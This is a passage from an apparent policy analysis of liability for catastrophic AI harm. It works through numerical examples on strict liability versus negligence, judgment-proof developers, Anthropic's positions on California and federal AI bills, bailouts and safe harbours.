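| $100 billion, always paid | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Yes |
| $100 billion, paid half the time | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million | No |
| $200 billion, paid half the time | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Yes |
| $100 billion under negligence, if the precaution is due care | $1 billion | $0 | $1 billion | Yes |

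The multiplier can make a company spend too much on precautions when it has no chance of escaping liability. A company certain to pay $200 billion for a $100 billion disaster would spend up to $1 billion a year to halve the chance of one, although this would prevent only $500 million of expected harm a year. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, therefore argue that courts should ordinarily award damages above the harm if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. On that view, a developer whose worm carried its name in the code should pay only for the harm, while a developer whose model secretly helped a terrorist should pay a multiple of it, because most such cases would never come to light. American courts instead consider how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is.

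Craswell's main point is that the multiplier is seldom strictly necessary. Careless companies are often more likely to have to pay than careful ones, which gives companies a second reason to be careful. Suppose courts would hold our company liable 60 per cent of the time if it skipped the precaution and 40 per cent if it took it. With damages of just $100 billion, its expected payments would fall by $400 million, from $600 million to $200 million, which justifies the precaution without any multiplier. This effect is probably weaker under strict liability, where the verdict does not depend on care.

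A very large penalty may also make a company less likely to have to pay it. Becker showed that if offenders care only about their expected payment, the state can deter them equally well and spend less on police and courts by catching fewer of them and raising the fine in proportion. But he added that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. If doubling a penalty from $100 billion to $200 billion cut the chance of paying from a half to a quarter, the developer's expected payment after a disaster would stay at $50 billion. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges in civil cases already sometimes find ways to limit liability for large-scale harm because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair.

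Sharing liability weakens the incentive too. If the developer and the business customer using its model each owe half the damages regardless of fault, the precaution saves the developer only $250 million, so the developer won't spend $300 million on it. The two companies could solve this by contract, with the customer paying part of the cost. A negligence rule also solves it in Shavell's model, because a developer that was careless bears the whole loss if its customer took care.

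### Doing less of the dangerous activity

After the company takes the precaution, it still has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing the disaster each year, so the expected harm is $500 million a year. How much of the activity the company does depends on whether it pays for this remaining risk.

Suppose the danger comes from one service, in which AI agents run industrial equipment without supervision. The service earns $700 million a year before safety costs and $400 million after paying for the precaution. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes the precaution keeps the $400 million and has reason to continue the service. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $500 million a year in damages, so it expects to lose $100 million. It will close the service, restrict it to less dangerous equipment or charge more for it.

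*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) uses taxis to show how liability affects prices. Careful taxi drivers still hit some pedestrians. If careful drivers owe nothing for these accidents, fares leave out the cost, and people take too many rides. Strict liability raises fares by the expected cost of the accidents, so some passengers travel another way. Similarly, strict liability would raise the price of the riskiest AI services relative to safer ones, and customers would shift toward the safer ones without needing to know anything about the risks.

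A regulator could in principle limit the activity directly. In practice, Shavell observes, regulation mostly governs the precautions companies take, not how much they produce. For instance, a rule might require that a human be able to stop the agents but let the developer sell as many as it likes.

The calculation for the AI service assumes that the $700 million is the service's full value. If the service also benefits people who don't pay for it, closing it could be a loss to society.

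### Shavell's four determinants

The state could also order the company to take the $300 million precaution. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four things that determine which approach is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

Developers usually know more than regulators do about their own models and about which safety measures work. In Shavell's formal model of liability and regulation, a regulator that cannot tell how risky each company is has to set one standard based on the average risk, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability lets each company respond to what it knows about its own risk. Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply, because they have to measure only the harm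 that occurred and not the care that would have been best.

But this advantage disappears if developers misjudge the risk. If the developer in the example believes the yearly chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, it will value the precaution at $50 million and refuse it, even if it would certainly have to pay the penalty after a disaster. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that competition will make this worse, because the companies most eager to develop and release models may be those that most overestimate the models' safety. A mandatory standard applies whatever a developer believes about the risk. A regulator may also know things that a developer does not, such as intelligence about terrorists' plans.

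A court cannot take more from a company than the company has, but a regulator can require a $300 million precaution from any company with $300 million, however large the disaster would be. This difference is the strongest argument for regulating tail risks.

Some AI disasters would be nearly impossible to trace to one developer. Suppose terrorists used an AI model to design a weapon, and investigators conclude that the model was equally likely to have come from any of three developers. Courts traditionally require the victim to show that a particular defendant more probably than not caused the harm. Each developer has only a one-third chance of being responsible, so none of them pays. If developers expect this, liability gives them little reason to prevent such misuse. Courts have sometimes made each company pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. Here each would owe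 a third of the loss, which would restore the right incentive if the court got the probabilities right.

Other harms have no obvious plaintiff. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of election interference, which may cause no physical injury or property damage that a court could compensate.

Liability creates administrative costs only when harm occurs, which Shavell writes in his survey may be a significant advantage when accidents are unlikely. In the example, 99 years out of 100 would pass without a lawsuit, while a regulator would have to pay its inspectors every year. But a trial after a disaster could be extremely expensive, and a final judgment can take years or even decades. In any case, the cost of inspectors is minor compared with a potential loss of $100 billion.

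Shavell concludes that liability suits the typical tort, while activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. AI catastrophes resemble the second group in scale, but regulators know less about how to prevent them than they do for many established hazards. This is a reason to use both liability and regulation.

In Shavell's formal model, combining liability with a regulatory standard is better than using either alone when the threat of liability is weaker than it should be but still strong enough to influence some companies. The regulator can then set a somewhat lower standard than it would without liability, because liability will induce the more dangerous companies to exceed it. If companies are very unlikely to be sued, or have very little to lose, liability adds nothing to the effect of the standard.

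### Anthropic's case for deterrence

The most detailed argument for deterrence made by an AI company is in a letter that Anthropic (2024) sent to a California legislator on 23 July 2024, when SB 1047 was before the state Assembly. That version of the bill would have let the state sue developers for large penalties over inadequate safety plans, even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic called this "pre-harm enforcement" and asked lawmakers to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead.

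Anthropic's main argument was that AI safety is a young field in which best practices are still a matter of original research, so a state agency could easily require the wrong things. It noted that its senior staff, including the chief executive, had spent months writing its safety policy, yet the company found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. Anthropic argued that a company facing liability would use its expertise to find the measures that work, and that the state would not need a new agency.

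Under the proposal, a developer whose models cost more than $100 million to train would have to publish a safety plan, but could decide what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state would act mainly against developers that had no plan, did not follow their plan or made false statements about it, and against imminent threats of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, which the bill defined as mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage, the quality of the plan would help determine whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

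That last provision made the proposal fault-based, so a developer with a good plan could cause a $100 billion disaster and owe nothing. If courts considered a plan without the $300 million precaution inadequate, the proposal could have led a developer to take that precaution. But it would have given a careful developer no financial reason to do less of the dangerous activity.

The proposal also depended on what other developers did. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its plan was weaker than best practice or the applicable standards and that weakness materially contributed to the catastrophe. If no leading developer bought the $300 million precaution, a court might not count it as best practice, and every developer could leave it out of its plan. Anthropic expected best practices to emerge as companies experimented, and they might, but a company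 that discovers an expensive precaution has some reason not to make it standard.

Anthropic thought that deterrence should appeal to sceptics, who could choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". That freedom is also a weakness, because a catastrophe would mostly harm other people, and a developer that thinks the risk is negligible will not respond to a penalty for it.

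Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since a rule that rewards good safety plans favours companies that already have them. But it also asked for clearer liability for itself, including for catastrophes that other people might cause with its models.

### What Anthropic has argued since

Lawmakers adopted many of the amendments. On 21 August 2024, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom in a letter that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that transparency alone would let companies publish very weak plans and face little more than public disapproval. He suggested stronger incentives, including more liability for catastrophes, private regulators with a stake in preventing them, and rules for insurance. He added that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years.

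Anthropic then endorsed SB 53, even though that law has no penalty for harm. It praised the law for preserving flexibility in how developers implement safety measures. In April 2026, Anthropic opposed Illinois's SB 3444, the immunity bill that OpenAI backed. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez calling that kind of protection a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

By June 2026, just under two years after the letter to Newsom, Anthropic wanted binding rules. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the company asked Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models. It also wanted governments to be able to stop dangerous deployments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Companies that broke the rules would owe civil penalties tied to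 their global annual revenue, and the penalties would rise with repeated violations (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic had opposed this kind of pre-harm enforcement in 2024, although it said then that its objection might not last.

Anthropic (2026) proposed in its June framework that compliance with federal rules should not in itself confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. This would rule out steps 4 and 5 on the scale of protection, but a company could still offer its compliance as evidence of care. Anthropic's overall position is now close to the joint use of regulation and liability in Shavell's model.

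### Should liability be central?

Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should fill gaps until proper regulation exists and support that regulation afterwards. They think lawmakers who had to choose one should probably choose regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the basic problem, which is that AI developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Weil would use other policies to address what liability misses.

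Economists often recommend a tax for this kind of problem, as with carbon emissions. Weil thinks a tax would work badly for AI, because nobody can easily measure how much each decision at a lab adds to the risk. But the harm itself will often be concentrated enough to trace to a particular system and its developer.

Much of the disagreement is about who can judge the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that judges and juries have the expertise, and expect that expert witnesses would have close ties to the companies. Weil answers that regulators face a harder version of the same problem, because they have to decide how strict to be before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can study an actual failure. This is persuasive about measuring the danger after an accident. But a developer chooses its precautions based on its own estimate of the danger beforehand, and a jury's later assessment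 doesn't help if that estimate was too low.

Weil's best argument is that strict liability gives developers a reason to invent new precautions. No one knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so a regulator cannot write a rule that requires it. Regulators can make companies adopt established practices, but they have little power to make them search for better ones. Under strict liability, a developer that finds a cheaper way to halve the risk keeps the savings. Negligence gives it less reason to look, because courts mostly ask whether it used the methods already available. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that strict liability gives developers an especially clear incentive to go beyond what regulation requires.

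They worry more than Weil about the harm to innovation. A developer collects only part of the benefit from a useful model, so making it pay for all the harm could stop projects that would do more good than harm. In the earlier example, the industrial service would lose its developer $100 million a year. If the service also gave the public $300 million of benefits that nobody paid for, closing it would leave society worse off. Weil proposes that the government subsidise those benefits directly and still charge the developer for the risk. With a $300 million subsidy, the service would survive, and the developer would still have an incentive to make it safer. That works if the government can identify the benefits, which may be no easier than identifying the risks.

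Van der Merwe and colleagues also object that courts develop the law slowly and that overconfident developers may ignore it. Weil accepts both concerns and proposes legislation to address them. A statute could make the liability rules clear before the first disaster, which matters because developers are influenced by what they expect to have to pay. Lawmakers could also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. An optimistic developer would then have to convince a more cautious insurer, and would start paying for the risk as soon as it released the model. Weil concedes that this is partly regulation, because a developer that could neither buy insurance nor raise enough capital to cover itself would not be allowed to release the model.

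Weil concedes other gaps. A developer may be unable to keep out a foreign government's hackers, however much it would have to pay for a breach. American courts can do little about a developer in China unless the two countries agree to enforce each other's judgments. Some harm is also too indirect to lead to liability. If Meta released a model that helped Chinese labs catch up, and OpenAI responded by rushing out a dangerous system, no court would make Meta pay for the harm that system caused.

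The two sides differ most over the largest catastrophes. Van der Merwe and colleagues treat a company's inability to pay as a reason to rely on regulation. Weil agrees that compensation alone cannot deter a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, but proposes that courts award punitive damages for near misses, which are smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. The case for relying mainly on liability therefore depends on whether such accidents happen often enough, and early enough, for developers to expect to pay for them.

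## What if the harm exceeds what the company can pay?

A company cannot lose more than it has, so a penalty far above its wealth deters it no more than one equal to its wealth. The biggest technology companies could pay for an AI accident that cost tens of billions of dollars, but no developer could pay for the worst catastrophes. Studies of polluting industries suggest that some companies take fewer precautions, or leave dangerous work to smaller firms, when this protects their main assets from liability.

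### The judgment-proof problem

The developer in the earlier example faces a 1 per cent chance each year of a $100 billion disaster, and could halve that chance for $300 million a year. It took the precaution when it could pay for all the harm. Now suppose it has only $40 billion. Without the precaution, it expects to pay $400 million a year in damages, because a disaster would cost it at most $40 billion. With the precaution, it expects to pay $200 million in damages plus the $300 million cost, or $500 million in total. It therefore declines the precaution, even though taking it would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year.

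Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the general result. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings a $100,000 liability exactly like one that brings a $30,000 liability. If *y* is the company's assets, it no longer minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L* but

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*y*, *L*)

where min(*y*, *L*) is the smaller of its assets and the loss. The fewer assets it has, the less it spends on care, and with very few assets it spends nothing. In the example, the developer needs at least $60 billion before the precaution pays for itself.

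The problem is less severe under negligence, because a company that takes due care avoids the whole expected payment instead of half of it. The table shows how much the $300 million precaution would save the developer each year under each rule, if courts regard it as due care.

| Developer's assets | Saving under strict liability | Takes the precaution? | Saving under negligence | Takes the precaution? |
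|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $100 million | No | $200 million | No |
| $40 billion | $200 million | No | $400 million | Yes |
| $80 billion | $400 million | Yes | $800 million | Yes |
| $100 billion or more | $500 million | Yes | $1 billion | Yes |

A developer that can pay between $30 billion and $60 billion takes the precaution under negligence, which excuses careful companies, but not under strict liability, which makes companies pay for harm however careful they were. A safe harbour that required the right precaution might also lead developers in this range to take it.

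Limited assets also encourage companies to do too much of a dangerous activity. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The same problem arises with the AI service that earned $700 million a year before safety costs. Under strict liability, a developer that could pay in full would close the service. A developer with only $40 billion in assets expects to make $200 million a year if it takes the precaution and $300 million if it doesn't, so it keeps the service open and skips the precaution. The service causes $1 billion a year in expected harm, of which victims bear $600 million. A negligence rule doesn't solve this problem, because a careful developer still doesn't pay for the remaining risk.

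The model leaves out the fact that money spent on precautions is money that victims can no longer collect, which makes precautions slightly cheaper for a company that expects to go bankrupt. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this could in theory even lead a poor company to take too much care. The effect is tiny in the example. Spending $300 million leaves the developer with $39.7 billion to lose, which reduces its expected payment by only $1.5 million a year.

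### The deterrence trap

A person who has no money can still be threatened with prison, but a company cannot. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, argues that a company's wealth therefore limits the largest meaningful fine, a limit he calls the deterrence trap. A small company that could not pay a $500,000 fine has no more to fear from one of $5 million.

The trap is worse when companies are unlikely to be caught. In Coffee's example, a company worth $10 million could gain $1 million by breaking the law, with an 8 per cent chance of being caught. Under the multiplier principle, the fine should be $12.5 million, which the company could not pay. If the chance of being caught is below 10 per cent, no fine on this company can make the crime unprofitable.

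A developer can therefore fall into the trap even if it could pay for the entire disaster. If courts would hold it liable only half the time, the penalty has to be $200 billion, as in the earlier example, but a developer with $100 billion could pay only half of that. It would need at least $120 billion in assets before any penalty could make the precaution worthwhile.

A developer that can't pay a large fine immediately might try to borrow the money or pay over many years. Coffee doubts that lenders would finance a large fine for a company that a court has just convicted, especially if victims were about to sue it as well. Instalments help only if the court charges enough interest, because paying a fine in 20 years costs the company much less than paying it today.

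Coffee was writing mainly about corporate crimes that are easy to hide, such as dumping toxic waste. The trap therefore matters less for a worm that investigators could trace than for a model that secretly helped someone build a weapon. Because that help would be hard to detect, the penalty would have to be a large multiple of the loss, and the loss alone might exceed the developer's assets.

Bankruptcy has kept the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from collecting large claims in full. The agency sought $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura for cleaning up contaminated sites. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the EPA recovered only a fraction of its claims, according to Akey and Appel's finance study of pollution.

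### Can frontier developers pay?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) tests whether leading AI companies could survive a sudden $20 billion liability. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, chose that figure because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. It is not an estimate of the harm an AI disaster would do.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft pass this test easily. In 2025, each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and a market value above $1 trillion. Each had more than the $60 billion that makes the precaution worthwhile, and could probably survive the $100 billion disaster in the example. A $1 trillion disaster would exceed the net assets of any of them.

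Trout found that the start-ups were in a much weaker position. Most of their value lay in algorithms, brands and the knowledge of their staff, which creditors would struggle to sell after a bankruptcy. California does not enforce non-compete clauses, so the staff could leave for a rival. A $20 billion bill would very plausibly have meant insolvency for smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere, whose annual revenue was then $100 million or less.

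Anthropic's position has changed the most. When Trout wrote, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year, so a $20 billion liability equalled ten years of revenue. In November 2026, Fortune reported from the company's securities filing that its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, the same liability would equal about three and a half months of revenue.

Even so, Anthropic may not have $20 billion to spare. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, and the filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. (Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of this was an accounting charge on convertible notes, so it is a poor guide to whether the company could survive a cash payment of that size.) If Anthropic went bankrupt, suppliers could claim for the contracts it had broken, and victims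 might have to share the remaining assets with them. Its ability to pay would depend heavily on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster.

The same was true of OpenAI in Trout's analysis. Investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, although it was losing billions of dollars a year. Trout thought OpenAI might be able to raise the money to pay a $20 billion liability, but that frightened investors might try to sell, which could quickly bankrupt it.

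Trout considered xAI safer than most start-ups, partly because it controlled a huge supercomputer and partly because Elon Musk, the world's richest person, backed it. The second reason is weak because shareholders do not normally have to pay a company's debts, so victims could collect from Musk only if he chose to pay them. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, as International Business Times UK reported in November 2026. This gives xAI a much richer owner, but whether victims could collect from SpaceX would depend on how the two businesses are legally connected.

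### What owners stand to lose

A developer's owners could lose more than its current assets are worth. Suppose investors value a developer at $400 billion because they expect large profits later, but selling everything it owns would raise only $40 billion. If a penalty bankrupts the developer, its owners lose the whole $400 billion. Shavell makes the related point, in a footnote to the 2005 paper, that an injurer generally takes more care if its gains from the activity would also be available to pay victims.

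How much the penalty adds to the developer's incentive to take care depends on what the disaster would do to those future profits. If customers would leave or the government would shut the developer down, the disaster itself might destroy $360 billion of the company's value. Halving a 1 per cent chance of that is worth $1.8 billion a year, so the developer should buy the $300 million precaution even if no law makes it pay. If the business would survive the disaster, it could pay victims out of its future profits, and a large penalty would give the owners an incentive for care that they would otherwise lack.

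On this view, the judgment-proof problem is most serious for a developer with few assets and poor prospects, which has little to lose and may gamble on releasing a dangerous model that could save the company. The problem is less serious for a developer that expects to become enormously profitable. But even that developer has no financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would ruin it and one that would do ten times as much harm.

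Trout concludes that inability to pay is probably not the most important reason why frontier developers take too little care. The race for market share, the overconfidence of founders, and competitors' ability to benefit from safety research they didn't pay for may each matter as much or more. Trout suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

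This is an intuition about two people, not evidence. Trout's financial test also stops at $20 billion, well below the losses where the problem is most severe. But if the intuition is right, it weakens the case for large penalties. A company that would behave the same with $80 billion at stake is not responding much to the prospect of losing money, so making it richer or the fine larger would not help.

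### Leaving the danger to a smaller company

So far we have assumed that the developer's assets are fixed, but a company can reduce what victims can collect. It can put a dangerous activity in a subsidiary with little money, or pay a small contractor to do it.

In 1973, for example, the American company Allied Chemical stopped making the pesticide Kepone itself and hired Life Sciences Products, a small firm that two of its former employees owned and ran. Allied sold the firm raw materials and bought the finished pesticide. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and emissions sometimes halted traffic nearby. In 1975 the EPA fined the firm $3.8 million and decided that the plant had to be dismantled. By then the firm was worth $32, so it never paid (Alberini and Austin, 1999, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*). Allied still incurred costs because it had also been discharging Kepone illegally.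 Coffee cites a 1978 *Fortune* article whose title put the cost of Allied's "ordeal" at $20 million.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this behaviour across the American economy. They studied hazards that cause disease many years after workers are exposed, which gives a small firm time to close before anyone sues. Using data from 1967 to 1980, they tested whether more small companies entered hazardous industries as the risk of liability grew. They found a link between changes in liability rules and the entry of small companies, and concluded that companies were probably separating hazardous work from their main assets. But small firms enter an industry for many reasons, and counting them does not show who moved the work or why.

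Alberini and Austin found mixed evidence that strict liability reduces the severity of toxic spills. They studied spills between 1987 and 1995, when the number of states that imposed strict liability for cleaning up contaminated sites rose from 27 to 40. They found that strict liability reduced severity only after they allowed for the fact that states with worse spills were more likely to adopt it. The result depends on how well their statistical model separates the effect of the law from the reasons for passing it.

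An earlier version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* reported signs that companies were moving risky processes to smaller firms, and suggested that this was widespread. A later version says only that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, and that their number had not necessarily grown. Together, the two versions suggest that liability can reduce accidents overall even if some companies avoid paying.

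The most informative study concerns parent companies and their subsidiaries. The 1980 Superfund law lets the EPA make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. When a subsidiary could not pay, some federal appeals courts held its parent liable if the parent controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. Other courts made the parent pay only in narrow circumstances, such as fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court sided largely with the narrower approach. It held that parents were liable if they had operated the polluting facility themselves or abused the corporate form, but not for ordinary supervision of a subsidiary.

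The ruling gave parent companies new protection in some states and changed little in others. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) used this difference as a natural experiment, comparing plants in the two groups of states from 1994 to 2003. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5 to 9 per cent relative to the other plants.

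The plants also made 15 to 17 per cent fewer process changes that would have reduced pollution. Akey and Appel found no clear change in output or employment, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they took less care, not because they produced more. The increase was concentrated among financially weaker subsidiaries, which fits the theory, because a parent's protection matters only when its subsidiary cannot pay.

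The study has some limits as evidence about AI. The plants reported their own emissions, although an EPA audit found that such reports were within 3 per cent of its surveyors' estimates in most industries. The study also measured routine pollution rather than rare disasters, and other environmental rules still applied to both groups of plants. Companies with more protection became only somewhat less careful, and most did not abandon precautions. The study supports the view that companies respond to how much of a loss they would bear, but it does not show how strongly they would respond to a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe.

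AI developers have some of the same options. A shell company could not afford to train a frontier model, but a small contractor could test one for dangerous abilities, or license one and use it to run industrial equipment. If the law held only the contractor liable, the developer would have less reason to check the contractor's work. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would prevent much of this by keeping the developer liable when other businesses use or modify its AI model.

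A technology company worth $2 trillion could put its riskiest AI work in a subsidiary with $5 billion, and under ordinary corporate law victims usually could not collect damages beyond that from the parent. Lawmakers could make the parent liable too. In his 1986 paper, Shavell expects this to reduce risk if the parent has enough money at stake and can control the subsidiary. Both conditions would usually hold for a technology company that owns an AI lab. They are less likely to hold for an investor with a small stake, who could lose a great deal of money without being able to make the lab safer.

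### When no payment could be large enough

If a developer can pay for a loss, a larger penalty can still influence it, though less so if it might escape liability. Once a loss would bankrupt the developer, any further harm makes no financial difference to it. This can distort its choice of which dangers to work on.

Suppose a developer with $40 billion faces a 1 in 100 chance each year of a $40 billion accident and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. It can halve either chance for $100 million a year. Halving the chance of the accident prevents $200 million of expected harm and saves the developer the same amount, so it takes that precaution. Halving the chance of the disaster prevents $500 million of expected harm but saves the developer only $20 million, because it can't pay more than $40 billion, so it declines that precaution even though it would prevent more harm.

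Some catastrophes could leave no functioning court to collect a payment. Trout notes that some experts think advanced AI could lead to human extinction. The expected penalty for extinction is zero, however large the statutory fine. Even without a penalty, the developer's owners and staff would have a powerful reason to avoid a disaster that would kill them. But they would bear only a tiny share of the total harm, so they might accept a risk that most other people would reject.

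Penalties could still help indirectly. Trout argues that if smaller catastrophes and existential ones have overlapping causes, reducing the risk of smaller ones should also reduce existential risk. In the example, if the precaution against the $40 billion accident also made the $1 trillion disaster less likely, the developer would take it anyway to protect its own $40 billion. Better containment may well be such a precaution, since it could stop both a destructive worm and a more capable model that tried to escape. But a developer would gain nothing financially from a precaution that helped only in the worst case.

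A regulator can require precautions without having to collect a fine afterwards. Insurance or a bond could also make the developer pay something in advance, though no insurer could cover the whole loss. If the harm would exceed what the developer can pay, a fine due only afterwards cannot by itself make the developer take enough precautions.

### The prospect of a rescue

A developer may also take less care because it expects a government bailout to limit its losses. Trout calls this charity hazard and lists it among the distortions that insurance might correct.

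The hope of a government rescue can undermine a penalty even when the developer has enough money to pay it. Suppose the developer has $100 billion and would certainly be found liable for the $100 billion disaster. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the government would step in and leave it to pay only $10 billion. It therefore expects to pay $55 billion after a disaster, so the precaution saves it $275 million a year, and it won't spend $300 million on it. If it expected no rescue, the precaution would save it $500 million a year.

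Governments could have strong reasons to step in. If hospitals, banks and public agencies depended on a developer's models, shutting the developer down could cause a second crisis. If it had hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments to suppliers, its failure could also bankrupt some of them. For similar reasons, judges may be reluctant to impose a ruinous fine. Coffee points out that such a fine falls largely on people who did nothing wrong, and expects some courts to avoid imposing one.

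Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has opposed a liability exemption for AI companies, but refusing an exemption in advance is easier than letting an essential company fail after a disaster. However, a catastrophe that killed thousands of people could make a rescue politically impossible. A developer's managers have to guess whether the government would rescue the company, and optimistic managers may assume it would.

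The effect of a rescue also depends on whether the owners keep the company. If the government pays the victims and lets the owners keep it, they have much less reason to be careful. If the government keeps the models running but takes the company away from its owners, they still lose everything. The US government did something close to this with General Motors in 2009, when a new company kept the factories operating and the old shareholders were left with almost nothing. A government that committed in advance to this kind of rescue could protect the public from a developer's collapse without giving its owners a reason to be careless.

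## Does a safe harbour weaken the incentive or sharpen it?

A safe harbour can weaken the incentive to take precautions or sharpen it. It gives a developer a strong reason to meet the standard and no financial reason to do more. If the standard is weak, a rich developer may take fewer precautions than it would without the safe harbour. But a developer that could never pay for a disaster may take a precaution it would otherwise skip if a good standard requires it.

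### A weak standard

In the earlier example, a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and can halve that chance for $300 million a year. Suppose it has $100 billion, enough to pay for all the harm, and is strictly liable unless it holds a safety certificate, in which case it owes nothing. To get the certificate, it only has to run tests that cost $100 million a year and cut the chance of disaster to 0.9 per cent.

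With the safe harbour, the developer buys the tests and stops. The $300 million precaution would cost it another $200 million (assuming the precaution includes the tests) and save it nothing. Without the safe harbour, it expects to pay:

- $1 billion a year in damages if it does nothing
- $1 billion a year if it only runs the tests ($100 million for the tests and $900 million in damages)
- $800 million a year if it takes the full precaution ($300 million for the precaution and $500 million in damages).

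The company therefore takes the full precaution. The total cost to society, including precautions and expected harm, is $1 billion a year with the safe harbour and $800 million without it. The safe harbour does no better than taking no precautions, because the tests cost exactly as much as the harm they prevent.

The certified developer also stops paying for the residual risk, so it does too much of the dangerous activity. Suppose the risk comes from the AI service that earned $700 million a year before safety costs. The certified developer keeps $600 million of that, even though the service causes $900 million a year in expected harm. Without a safe harbour, a strictly liable developer would close the service, as explained earlier.

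If the ordinary rule were negligence, removing the safe harbour could bring back the precaution but would not lead the developer to close the service, because a careful developer is not liable for residual risk under negligence either.

### A good standard

Now suppose the certificate requires the $300 million precaution. The developer with $100 billion would take it anyway, so the safe harbour doesn't change its level of care. But a developer with $40 billion, which declines the precaution under strict liability, would now take it. The safe harbour lowers the assets a developer needs before the precaution is worthwhile from $60 billion to $30 billion, just as negligence does.

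More generally, suppose a precaution costs *c* and cuts the chance of disaster from *p*₀ to *p*₁. A strictly liable developer that can't pay for all the damage takes the precaution if its assets exceed *c*/(*p*₀ − *p*₁). If the precaution brings immunity, that threshold falls to *c*/*p*₀. It falls most for precautions that barely reduce the risk. The weak tests are worthwhile for a strictly liable developer only if it has $100 billion in assets, but with immunity $10 billion is enough. So a safe harbour strengthens the incentive to meet whatever standard it is attached to, even a poor one.

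The table shows the yearly chance of disaster after each developer has made its cheapest choice.

| Developer's assets | Strict liability, no safe harbour | Safe harbour for the weak tests | Safe harbour for the $300 million precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 1% | 0.9% | 1% |
| $40 billion | 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| $100 billion | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

The developer with $20 billion goes without the good certificate because it costs too much. The weak certificate somewhat strengthens the incentives of the two poorer developers but greatly weakens those of the rich one. Since the largest technology companies have far more than $60 billion, a safe harbour is more likely to weaken their incentives than strengthen them.

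An exception is a rich developer that expects to escape liability. As noted earlier, a developer with $100 billion declines the precaution if courts would hold it liable only half the time, and doubling the penalty would not help because the developer could not pay it. If the precaution brings immunity, it saves the developer $500 million a year, so the developer buys it.

Immunity can even lead a developer to take more care than full liability does. The developer with $100 billion expects total costs of $800 million a year without a certificate, so it would accept any standard that cost less. Earlier, it refused to spend another $200 million to cut the chance of disaster from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent. If the certificate also required that precaution, the developer would pay $500 million for both precautions. The extra precaution would be useful if courts undervalued the disaster, but wasteful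 if the regulator had overestimated its benefit.

### Why escaping liability is a stronger incentive

The drop from $60 billion to $30 billion is an example of Proposition 1 in Shavell's paper on the judgment-proof problem. The proposition compares strict liability with negligence, but its logic also applies to a safe harbour with a good standard, because a company that takes the required care owes nothing under either negligence or a safe harbour.

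As before, *x* is what the company spends on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, *L* is the loss and *y* is the company's assets. The level of care that is best for society, *x*\*, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, and courts treat *x*\* as due care. The argument has five steps and assumes that the company considers only its expected costs.

1. Under strict liability, a company with less than *L* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. If *y* is very small, even the first dollar of care saves less than a dollar, so the company spends nothing. Richer companies spend more because they have more to protect, but they reach *x*\* only when *y* equals *L*.
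2. Under negligence, the company can spend *x*\* and owe nothing, or spend less and risk its assets. If it spends less, its calculation is the same as under strict liability, so it takes the same inadequate care.
3. A company whose assets are smaller than *x*\* will not take due care, because that would cost more than it could ever lose.
4. As a company gets richer, carelessness becomes more expensive while the cost of due care stays the same. So if due care is worthwhile for one company, it is worthwhile for every richer company too.
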